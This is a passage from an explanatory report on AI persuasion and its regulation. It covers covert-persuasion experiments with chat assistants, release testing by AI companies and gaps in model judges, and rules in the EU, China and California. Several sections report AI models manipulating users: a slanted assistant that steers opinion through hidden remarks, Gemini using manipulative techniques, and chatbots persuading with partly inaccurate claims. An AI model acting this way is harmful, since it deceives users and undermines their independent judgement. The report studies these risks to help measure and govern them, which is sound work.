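That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so limited reach explains only part of the gap.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people in the other group might not have read about basic income for weeks. Among those who had an opportunity to read about it in the last 24 hours, the hidden effect was about 0.10, three times the average, although these people may have differed in other ways. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect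 faded at that rate, it would fall from 21 points to about 8, still far more than 1.

Secrecy does not seem to have been the main problem, because a slanted assistant can persuade people once they are discussing the subject at length. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

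Users in the hidden-persuasion group did become slightly more suspicious. They rated the assistant as a little more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to use it.

The small, unnoticed doses of propaganda that Goebbels favoured had very little effect in this experiment, even on an issue where Velez and colleagues expected opinions to be easy to change. A determined company could do more than they did, for instance by training its model to persuade rather than just giving it instructions. Eight weeks of remarks on one subject is also far less exposure than the Nazi regime achieved by repeating its themes for twelve years in every medium.

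### Does limited attention prevent mass persuasion?

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that audience size usually determines how much a message achieves, because it varies far more than persuasiveness does. The figures above fit this argument. The Lego-style cartoons had more than 600 times as many views as the deepfakes of Ukrainian lawmakers, while the best of eight strategies in the petition experiment produced only about one and a half times as many extra signatures as the worst.

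Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will continue to follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. People may also object to hearing from a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most experiments expose people to AI persuasion without measuring whether they consider it a legitimate way to campaign.

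The main counterargument is that AI makes propaganda cheap. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator says generative AI has lowered the cost enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns. Cheap production can also increase reach, because nobody knows in advance which video will spread. Suppose one video in 1,000 becomes a huge hit. A studio that makes ten a year can expect one hit a century, while a group that uses AI to make 1,000 a year can expect one a year.

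Making many videos in the hope that one succeeds works best for the first groups to try it. If everyone makes 100 times as many videos, people will still have limited time to watch them, so each video's chance of success must fall. Cheap production would then help small groups compete with large ones without increasing total persuasion much. Nyhan and colleagues similarly expect AI to help weaker actors most.

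Conversation might get around the shortage of attention in a different way. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that friends and partners probably influence people much more than mass media do, and that the limit on persuasion is the time available for personal contact. An AI could supply that time to millions of people at once, especially as a romantic companion. The eight-week study is some evidence against this, since its participants used the same assistant for twelve weeks. But they used it for tasks such as planning trips, which is not much like a friendship. The hidden arguments had a larger effect on people who already trusted the assistant (0.06 compared with 0.02), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

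Reach is also a reason to worry about hidden persuasion. If a chatbot with 100 million users shifted opinion by 1 point, it would change about a million people's answers. An open conversation is 21 times as effective, but it would change as many answers only if about one user in 21 agreed to have it. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rely on, and it comes from people paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Still, a company controls what its chatbot tells every user, but can't easily get them to have a political argument.

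That last limit depends on users being able to leave. Nyhan and colleagues worry that governments that control the development of AI could build their preferred account of events into it. If every chatbot a government allowed gave the same biased account, users who noticed would have no better one to switch to, and the government could have the chatbots raise political subjects as often as it liked. Even then, people might stop listening, just as many Germans avoided the newsreel despite Goebbels's efforts.

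## How AI systems are tested for persuasion risk

The largest AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs with the dangers they check for before releasing a model, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of these dangers in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added it to its own five months later.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company handles severe risks. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be enough to expect extra harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

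Researchers can't test directly whether a model has reached this level, because doing so would mean causing severe harm. Google DeepMind therefore also sets a lower alert threshold. When a model reaches it, experts assess how close the model is to the main threshold, and the company draws up a response plan. Most plans add safeguards, such as extra safety training or monitoring of users. But if the experts think the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold, the company may change the alert threshold instead.

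Before the company releases a model that reaches the main threshold to the public, the model needs a safety case, which is a written argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The reviewers may consider other companies' models. If those are equally capable and have fewer safeguards, one more release adds little risk. That argument is reasonable for a single release, but every company could make it about the others' models. It would be especially easy to make about persuasion risk, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o.

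Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such test. The company recruited 610 people in the UK through an online platform. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. The researchers measured changes in participants' opinions and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the flashcards on most measures. It was not significantly more effective than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not come near the alert threshold.

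The report's account of this test gives no figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how near "near" would be. The test was also too small to rule out a modest improvement over the previous model. Even if 421 people talked to each model, and about half of them changed their answer, the margin of error on the difference would be:

*1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 421) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points*

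A new model could therefore change the minds of several more people in every hundred without the test detecting it. Google DeepMind has continued this testing, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers manipulation in about 14 pages, including tests by outside evaluators.

### OpenAI and the others

In its first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI graded persuasion risk from low to critical, as it did the risks from cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It would release a model only if the grade was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

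In the stricter April 2025 version of its risk framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion is neither a tracked danger nor named in OpenAI's list of research categories for possible severe dangers that don't yet qualify, so no score on a persuasion test would delay a release. OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

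Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given additional training for a particular purpose. His objection also applies to persuasion, because OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o made it considerably more persuasive, and other people can fine-tune a model to persuade.

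Anthropic published a study of its models' persuasiveness in April 2024. People rated their agreement with a claim, read a short argument written by a model or a person, and rated the claim again. The study was research, and Anthropic did not commit to act if a model reached a particular score. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, weapons and cybersecurity among the capabilities that xAI assesses.

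The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on British adults. The experiments are much larger than any company's release test and measure opinions, donations and the accuracy of the models' claims. But the institute can't stop a company from releasing a model, whatever the results.

### Trials with people

Only a trial with people can show whether a model changes anyone's mind. The most detailed trial design published by a developer is by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Participants rate their opinion from 0 to 100, either exchange at least five rounds of messages with the model or read cards, and then rate their opinion again. The researchers separately count people who start on the opposite side from the model and "flip", and people who start neutral or on the model's side and move further in its direction.

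Each result is an odds ratio. If 30 of 100 people switch sides after talking to the model, and 20 of 100 switch after reading the cards, the odds are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7.

An odds ratio depends as much on the cards as on the model. A ratio of 1 could mean that neither persuaded anyone, or that both persuaded a lot of people. Gemini seemed least persuasive about health, but the researchers presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, and these cards were unusually persuasive. A control group that read nothing about the subject would have shown how persuasive Gemini and the cards each were.

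Akbulut and colleagues also invented the organisations that participants could donate to. To stop people from looking these up, they did not let anyone leave the browser window during the study, so nobody could look up the model's claims either. A test that prevents checking may overestimate how well false claims would work on people who can check them, as German soldiers on leave could check the newsreel.

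Results from one country may not hold in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US, so the 610 British participants in the release test are a narrow basis for judging a model that people use worldwide. Ethics also limits what these trials can cover. It would be wrong to talk a sick person out of treatment for an experiment, so the researchers used made-up supplements for problems such as poor sleep. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. Google DeepMind is looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held beliefs.

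### Simulated users and model judges

Trials with people are slow, so developers also have one model play the user while another tries to persuade it. This costs little and harms nobody. But the simulated user has no vote to cast or money to lose, and a change in its stated opinion is poor evidence that a person would change theirs. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real people. Google DeepMind uses such conversations only to count attempts at manipulation, which seems right, though the counts are probably higher than they would be with real people.

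Researchers usually use another model to count persuasive techniques in an AI system's replies. Google DeepMind used one to identify eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and pressure to conform. The researchers checked its decisions against human ratings of 499 replies and used it only on conversations about public policy, where they had tested it.

A judge's mistakes matter most when manipulation is rare:

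*reported rate = true rate × share of cases caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate*

Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If 5 percent of the replies are manipulative, the judge will flag 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 8.8 percent, of all replies. Akbulut and colleagues reported the same rate for the version without manipulative instructions. The error rates in this example are invented, but they show that false alarms could make up more than half of a low score.

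A bigger problem is that none of the eight techniques is simply stating something false as fact. King contrasts harmful manipulation, which exploits people's emotional and cognitive weaknesses, with beneficial persuasion through facts and evidence. The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 British experiments fit neither description, because they overwhelmed people with claims, about 30 percent of which were inaccurate. A model could do that without appealing to fear or guilt, and the judge would find no manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation to include misrepresenting information, so the gap is in the measurement, and they could fill it by adding a fact-checker.

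### Will the model try?

Some tests measure only whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion. PersuSafety, a benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues describe, checks whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and whether pressure changes their response. Outside evaluators sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found that it rarely gave an overtly harmful response.

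Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests can reveal that it readily writes recruitment material for terrorists. Such a test is less useful for ordinary political persuasion, where a harmful request may look exactly like a legitimate one. A campaign worker and a foreign intelligence officer might both ask for the best arguments against a candidate's tax policy. Refusals also offer no protection if someone can download the model and remove its safety training.

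A model that manipulates more often may not be any better at it. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it was instructed only to help the user reach a decision, but Google DeepMind found no sign that this made it more effective. In the larger study, replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while replies that maligned an out-group were associated with more. These correlations don't show which techniques work, because the model may have appealed to fear when a conversation was already going badly. A developer that ranked its models only by how often they used manipulative techniques could still get the order wrong.

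### A specification for a better test

Suppose that a company wants to know whether its new model would help a campaign win support for a national policy. The following design uses what the experiments have shown so far. The company recruits equal numbers of people who support the policy, oppose it and are undecided, because AI changed attitudes mostly among the unconvinced but increased petition signing mostly among supporters. It then randomly assigns each person to one of five groups:

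| Group | What people get | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A chat with the model about something unrelated | Shows what people would do anyway |
| Human campaigner | A text conversation with a trained canvasser | Shows whether AI adds to what campaigns can already do |
| Accurate AI | A persuasive chat in which a fact-checker replaces false claims with true ones | Shows the effect of persuasion that keeps to the truth |
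| Unfiltered AI | The same chat without the fact-checker | Shows what false claims add |
| AI avatar | The accurate version, spoken by a face on video | Shows what a face and voice add |

The accurate and unfiltered versions should make about the same number of claims, at the same speed and length, so that they differ only in how many claims are true. For every group, the researchers report the number of claims and the share that are false, and professional fact-checkers review a sample. Participants can open other browser windows, and the researchers record how many look something up.

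Before the full test, a company should also try several sets of instructions, and a version of the model fine-tuned to persuade, on a small sample of people and use whichever works best. GPT-5 persuaded nearly twice as many people when it was told only to persuade as when it was also told to use information. A company that tried only the second set of instructions would have badly underestimated how persuasive its model could be.

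After the conversation, everyone rates the policy again and gets the same invitation to sign a real petition, whatever their final opinion. The researchers ask for opinions again after one month and six months, since most of the effect of AI persuasion seems to fade within that time.

The researchers should correct the false claims made to the unfiltered group straight away, because waiting would leave people misinformed for months. They should also discard any petition signature that the person doesn't confirm after the correction. Correcting the claims early means the researchers can't cleanly measure how long the effect of false claims lasts, since the later surveys will capture the effects of the claims and the correction together. They can still use those surveys to check whether the claims' influence returns after the correction, and use the accurate group to measure how long persuasion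 lasts.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth finding. A common rule of thumb gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference:

*people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

Here *p* is the share of people likely to sign and *d* is the difference. For a signing rate of 30 percent and a difference of 5 points, the formula gives 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05², or 1,344 people per group. Finding that difference separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided takes three times as many people, so five groups need 20,160. Paying them £12 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost about £81,000. The canvassers' time (roughly 1,000 hours), the avatar and the later surveys would add to that, and a company should repeat the test in more than one country. The total would still be a small expense for a company that trains the most advanced models.

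A laboratory can't measure reach, but a company knows how many people use its chatbot and can estimate how many discuss politics with it:

*people whose position changes = users × share who discuss the policy × effect after one month*

If 5 percent of 50 million users discuss the policy, and the effect after a month is 4 percentage points, about 100,000 people would change their position. All three input numbers are invented. Before it sees the results, the company should decide what total would trigger an alert. That choice is as much a political judgement as a scientific one, and a close referendum might justify a lower threshold.

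Comparing the accurate and unfiltered versions would also help the company decide how to respond to an alert. If false claims made the model much more persuasive, better fact-checking would make it more accurate and less persuasive. If they added nothing, as the existing evidence tentatively suggests, fact-checking would still be worthwhile but wouldn't make the model less persuasive, so the company would have to limit who can use it for campaigns or how it raises political subjects.

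Because the test uses a single conversation with a stranger, it would miss some of the more worrying possibilities. A companion chatbot might gain influence over months of friendship, and a government might allow only chatbots that agree with it.

### Is persuasion a severe risk?

Much of the case against treating persuasion as a severe risk comes from OpenAI's criteria. Persuasion is not new, and its effects are usually neither immediate nor irreversible. Most estimates of how much Hitler's speeches increased the Nazi vote were close to zero, and the persuasive effect of AI conversations shrank to about a seventh of its original size within 5 to 10 months. Google DeepMind does track the risk but recommends only moderate protection against theft of a manipulative model. It argues that the harm would come slowly, that society can defend itself, and that stricter security would hold back innovation.

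Persuasiveness is also hard to separate from usefulness. The ability to produce many relevant facts quickly lets a model talk people out of conspiracy theories, and it would help a doctor's chatbot explain why a vaccine is safe. A company that limited this ability would make its model worse at both. It may be better to restrict particular uses, as OpenAI does with political campaigning.

The argument that persuasion is reversible is the weakest part of this case. Even if opinions change back, election results usually stand and deaths cannot be undone. A campaign needs voters to stay persuaded only until they vote, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. By the published estimate, the radio station RTLM was responsible for about a tenth of the violence in the Rwandan genocide. AI can also hold a separate conversation with each of millions of people, which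 no older propagandist could do.

OpenAI's criteria also require that a risk be measurable, and persuasion is easier to measure than most dangers. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they rely on exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks. They can observe persuasion directly by counting the people who change their answer or sign a petition. Restrictions on use also depend on such measurements, because a rule that a model must not manipulate people does little good unless someone checks whether the model follows it.

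The weak results outside paid experiments suggest that most persuasion campaigns would fail, and none of this evidence shows that today's models could do harm on the scale of a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's regular testing and moderate security seem about right for this kind of danger. OpenAI's decision to stop grading its models for persuasion is harder to defend, because it could have concluded that the risk was not yet severe and kept grading them so that it would notice if that changed.

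## Rules on manipulation, deception and labelling

Laws in the European Union, China and some American states now cover some AI persuasion, whether or not companies test for it. Such laws can ban manipulative techniques, restrict false content, require people to disclose that content came from AI, or limit how campaigns select and reach their audience.

| Target | Rule | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
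| Manipulative technique | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| False content | California's AB 2839 and AB 2655 | Restricted deceptive deepfakes about elections | A judge struck both down in August 2025 |
| Hidden origin | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Requires chatbots to identify themselves, and labels on deepfakes and some text | Applies since August 2026 |
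| Hidden origin | China's labelling measures | Require visible and hidden labels on AI-made content | Apply since September 2025 |
| Scale and targeting | EU regulation on political advertising | Requires labels on political ads and limits the use of personal data | Applies in full since October 2025 |
| Scale and targeting | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Has signatories assess the risk of large-scale manipulation | Voluntary, published July 2025 |

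### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break its ban on manipulation into four conditions, and a case has to meet all of them:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
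3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably reducing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm as a fifth condition for the ban. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, since a model can learn manipulative techniques in training. The guidelines, which don't bind the courts, recommend reading the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines.

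The harm condition excludes most political persuasion. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and someone who votes for a different party after talking to a chatbot has suffered none of these. Damage to society can make such harms worse, but is not on the main list itself. Brief and reversible effects also count for less, and most of the effect of AI conversations on opinions fades within months.

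Hateful propaganda is a more likely target. The guidelines' examples of physical harm include a chatbot that encourages violence against minorities. If someone used AI to make a new *Jud Süß*, with an invented rape and a call to expel Jews, a regulator would have to prove only that the film was reasonably likely to lead to an attack, not that it had led to one. Even that could be difficult, because the link between *The Birth of a Nation* and lynchings is still uncertain after a study of every county where it was shown.

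The EU amended Article 5 of its AI Act in July 2026 but left the wording on manipulation unchanged. According to the Act's *Prohibited AI Practices*, the amendment bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans come into force on 2 December 2026.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The ban doesn't cover what the European Commission calls lawful persuasion. A lawful persuader is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to decide. It may appeal to "reason and emotions". Manipulation is usually covert, exploits psychological weaknesses, and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. So a charity's chatbot that saddens people with a true account of hungry children is engaged in lawful persuasion if it is open about wanting a donation.

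This distinction has little to do with how strongly a message affects people. In the eight-week experiment, hidden arguments moved opinion far less than a single open conversation did. Yet the hidden arguments look more like manipulation, while the open conversation was lawful persuasion if its claims were accurate. Drawing the line there makes sense if the purpose is to protect people's ability to make their own decisions, because a covert attempt is disrespectful even when it fails. But the ban would do little to prevent large changes in public opinion.

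Information-heavy persuasion doesn't fit either description well. In the 2025 British experiments, the models argued openly, but the most persuasive conversations contained about 22 claims, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The guidelines count false information as a deceptive technique if it is meant to deceive people or does so. They generally excuse a model that makes things up incidentally, provided the company has warned users and added safeguards. The excuse doesn't cover sensitive uses such as elections, so a party that campaigned with such a chatbot could not rely on it. The party would probably still escape the ban, because a changed vote isn't significant harm.

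The guidelines draw on EU consumer law. The EU's highest court has held that under this law even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. That standard could cover the shopping chatbots that described unsponsored books in flat, discouraging language. It is much harder to apply to politics, because a regulator would have to decide how much a politician may omit. The German film about Katyn was deceptive partly because it left out Nazi atrocities, but campaign speeches also leave out the other side's best points.

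Under the guidelines, a companion app that makes users dependent on it and could lead to suicidal behaviour is a source of significant harm, but one that is merely more engaging because it seems human is not. By that standard, an emotional plea from a companion chatbot that keeps someone chatting for another minute is probably legal, although the same plea every night for a year might not be.

The Act exempts scientific research and most testing before release, so developers can still study manipulative techniques. The testing exemption does not cover trials in real-world conditions.

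### Manipulation in the EU code for general-purpose AI

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers manipulation by general-purpose AI (GPAI) more broadly. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and requires signatories to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

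Because the definition includes persuasion, a model could pose this risk without saying anything false. The code doesn't require harm to a particular person, and it mentions damage to democratic processes. It also treats the number of users as a source of risk, with particular emphasis on conversations with several exchanges. This approach fits the evidence better than Article 5 does, since total influence depends on reach as well as the effect per person. The code's focus on personalised targeting fits less well, because personal information made chatbots only 0.4 points more persuasive in the British experiments.

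A company that signs the chapter has to consider manipulation even if its own safety framework, like OpenAI's, leaves out persuasion. But signing is voluntary, and each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) also objects that the wording is too abstract to protect elections, and wants the code to name concrete threats such as messages that discourage people from voting.

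The code is stricter about measurement. It calls for evaluations of high scientific quality, which a company can demonstrate with, for example, large enough samples and checks of statistical power. By that standard, Google DeepMind's trial of Gemini 3 Pro looks too small to compare successive models.

### Labelling in the EU and China

Article 50 of the AI Act addresses chatbots and content whose AI origin is hidden. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a chatbot must make clear from the start that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. People and organisations must label any deepfakes they publish, as well as AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest. Developers must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

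These duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU had postponed other parts of the Act a few days earlier, but Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that this date stayed the same. The only exception was for developers whose systems were already on the market, who had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

The labelling rules have large exceptions. Text needs no label if an editor or someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. DC Weekly, the Russian site that published its AI model's notes by mistake, could hardly have claimed this exception, because checking the spelling isn't enough. But a covert foreign operation is unlikely to obey the rule anyway. The Act also exempts people who make deepfakes privately, unless they regularly earn money from them, so X users who fake explosions for a share of the platform's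 revenue might have to label their videos, while someone doing it for fun would not.

Satire needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Explosive Media's Lego-style cartoons may not count as deepfakes, since viewers wouldn't mistake them for real footage.

China's rules put more of the burden on platforms and AI tools. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require a visible label on AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The visible label must remain when someone downloads or copies the content. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* adds that nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide the labels, or supply tools for doing so. When enforcement began, Zhipu AI added a disclaimer to text copied from its chatbot, according to Caixin Global's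 *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

Readers who learn from a correct label that AI wrote an article still have to find out whether its claims are true, which is harder where the state controls the news media. AI labels also don't cover deception by older methods. *Der ewige Jude* would have needed no label, because Hippler shot much of it with cameras in real streets.

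### Do labels make messages less persuasive?

The best evidence so far suggests that AI labels don't make written arguments less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the experiment that Hedrih reported. GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers gave each of 1,601 Americans one of these messages. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

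The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points *more* than people who saw no label, and the true difference could be anywhere from 1.73 points less to 1.96 more. That puts a limit on how much good the label could have done:

*largest plausible reduction = 1.73 ÷ 9.74 ≈ 18 percent*

About 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

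The word "expert" may have cancelled out some distrust, though, and a plain "AI-generated" label might do more. In the group without labels, 31 percent already assumed that AI had written the message, so they would have learned nothing new from a label. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and corrected the factual errors in the messages beforehand. The finding on accuracy is therefore less worrying than it sounds, since people had no reason to rate a true message as less accurate because a machine had written it. The experiment doesn't show what effect a label would have on a message full of errors.

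Some earlier studies did find a penalty for the AI label. In one, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But people may call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed.

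The evidence for labelling deepfakes is stronger than the evidence for labelling text. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, a specific warning removed at least half of a deepfake's influence. The EU's rule on deepfakes is therefore more likely to reduce deception than its rule on text.

A more useful label for a chatbot might name whoever instructed it to persuade. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. In the eight-week experiment, users knew they were talking to an AI assistant but not that it was trying to change their views. In this case, Article 50 would only require telling them that the chatbot is an AI, which they already knew.

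### Political advertising

EU Regulation 2024/900, summarised in the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, requires political advertisements to carry a label and disclose who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular people. Online advertisers need people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as religion or health, or target anyone more than a year below voting age.

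Limits on targeting may matter even though chatbots in experiments were only slightly more persuasive when given personal information about the people they talked to. Targeting can be used to choose who gets the message as well as to tailor the argument. In the petition experiments, AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, so a campaign that could find its supporters cheaply would collect more signatures with the same chatbot.

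One side effect of the rules is that Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, days before the rules fully applied. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the decision to unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. Google had announced a similar withdrawal in November 2024. An opinion article in Euronews (2025) argues that the withdrawals will harm think tanks and charities as well as politicians. Unpaid posts remain legal, which favours people who already have a large following or a network of fake accounts.

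### California's deepfake laws and free expression

In September 2024 California tried to restrict false content directly by passing AB 2839, which banned deceptive AI-made or altered political advertisements within 120 days of an election unless they carried a label saying "manipulated". The law also let people sue social media users who shared such material. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes that users reported.

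Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of the presidential candidate Kamala Harris, challenged AB 2839 in court. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked the law within weeks and struck it down on 29 August 2025. According to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025), Mendez found that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he accepted the state's interest in honest elections but thought the state could protect them with fewer restrictions on speech. Requiring labels did not solve the problem, because forcing a satirist to add one compels speech.

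Mendez had struck down AB 2655 earlier that month. Particle News' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban* reports that this ruling rested on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, and did not decide the free speech question. Daily Journal, however, says both rulings rested on constitutional grounds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), a separate California law that requires candidates and campaign committees to disclose their own use of AI in advertisements was still in force at the time.

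American objections to such laws go beyond satire. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that, under a 2012 Supreme Court ruling on false claims of having won military medals, a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Goldman (2024), in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law*, adds that both California laws were vague about what they covered, and that AB 2655 made platforms handle removal requests from anyone. A platform that gets thousands of complaints in the last week of a campaign will probably delete content before checking whether the complaints are valid.

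A spokesperson for California's governor replied in Fortune (2024) that the laws protected democracy and left satire "alive and well". The experiments give this defence only modest support. Deepfakes of invented scandals were not consistently more effective than the same scandals in text, so it is hard to justify restricting deepfakes specifically on the grounds that they are more powerful. They are still a kind of forgery, and a law that only banned presenting a fake recording as genuine would be easier to defend than one that also applies to jokes.

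The history of film propaganda strengthens the free-expression argument, because a ban on false content depends on the honesty of the officials and courts that apply it. In 1944 the Soviet government would have classed the German film about Katyn as disinformation and its own film as fact.

### Would a duty to be accurate help?

None of these rules generally requires a chatbot's claims to be true. Such a duty would make most sense for the company that runs the chatbot, because people in the experiments hardly noticed false claims and had little time to check them.

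A regulator wouldn't have to rule on each statement. It could draw a random sample of claims, each from a different conversation, and estimate the share that are false. If 100 out of 1,000 are false, the margin of error is:

*1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or about 2 percentage points*

That is precise enough to tell a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time from one that is wrong 30 percent of the time, and it punishes nobody for a single mistake. Regulators would still have to agree on what counts as false, and many political claims are disputed. If they left out the disputed claims, a chatbot could mislead people on those subjects without penalty.

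People would be better informed but probably no harder to persuade, since false claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. A company might also reach its accuracy target by having its chatbot make fewer claims, which would probably make it less persuasive. In either case, persuasion could still be one-sided, because a chatbot could pass every accuracy check while giving true facts in support of one party and never mentioning the other.

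### Relying on competing sources

Other sources can supply what a one-sided persuader leaves out. Soldiers on leave did this for German newsreel audiences, and foreign radio did it for many civilians. On this view, a government should put preventing anyone from controlling all the messages people receive ahead of policing each message.

German radio is the best argument for this. The stations that seem to have reduced the Nazi vote under earlier governments began to increase it once Hitler was in control. A system that lets a decent government stop dangerous people from reaching the public will also be available to those people if they win power.

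Competition can also fail. *The Birth of a Nation* spread through a country with a free press, and its critics did not stop the second Klan from adopting the robes worn in the film. A correction may also come too late for an election, and people who follow little political news may never hear it.

Chatbots create a further difficulty because their conversations are private. Anyone could buy a ticket to a film and publish a response, but a party's opponents can't rebut what its chatbot tells a voter in private. Competing sources would be a better check on chatbots if companies had to publish the political instructions they give them and let outside researchers question the chatbots. This wouldn't restrict anyone's speech, but it would help only people who could still choose a different chatbot.
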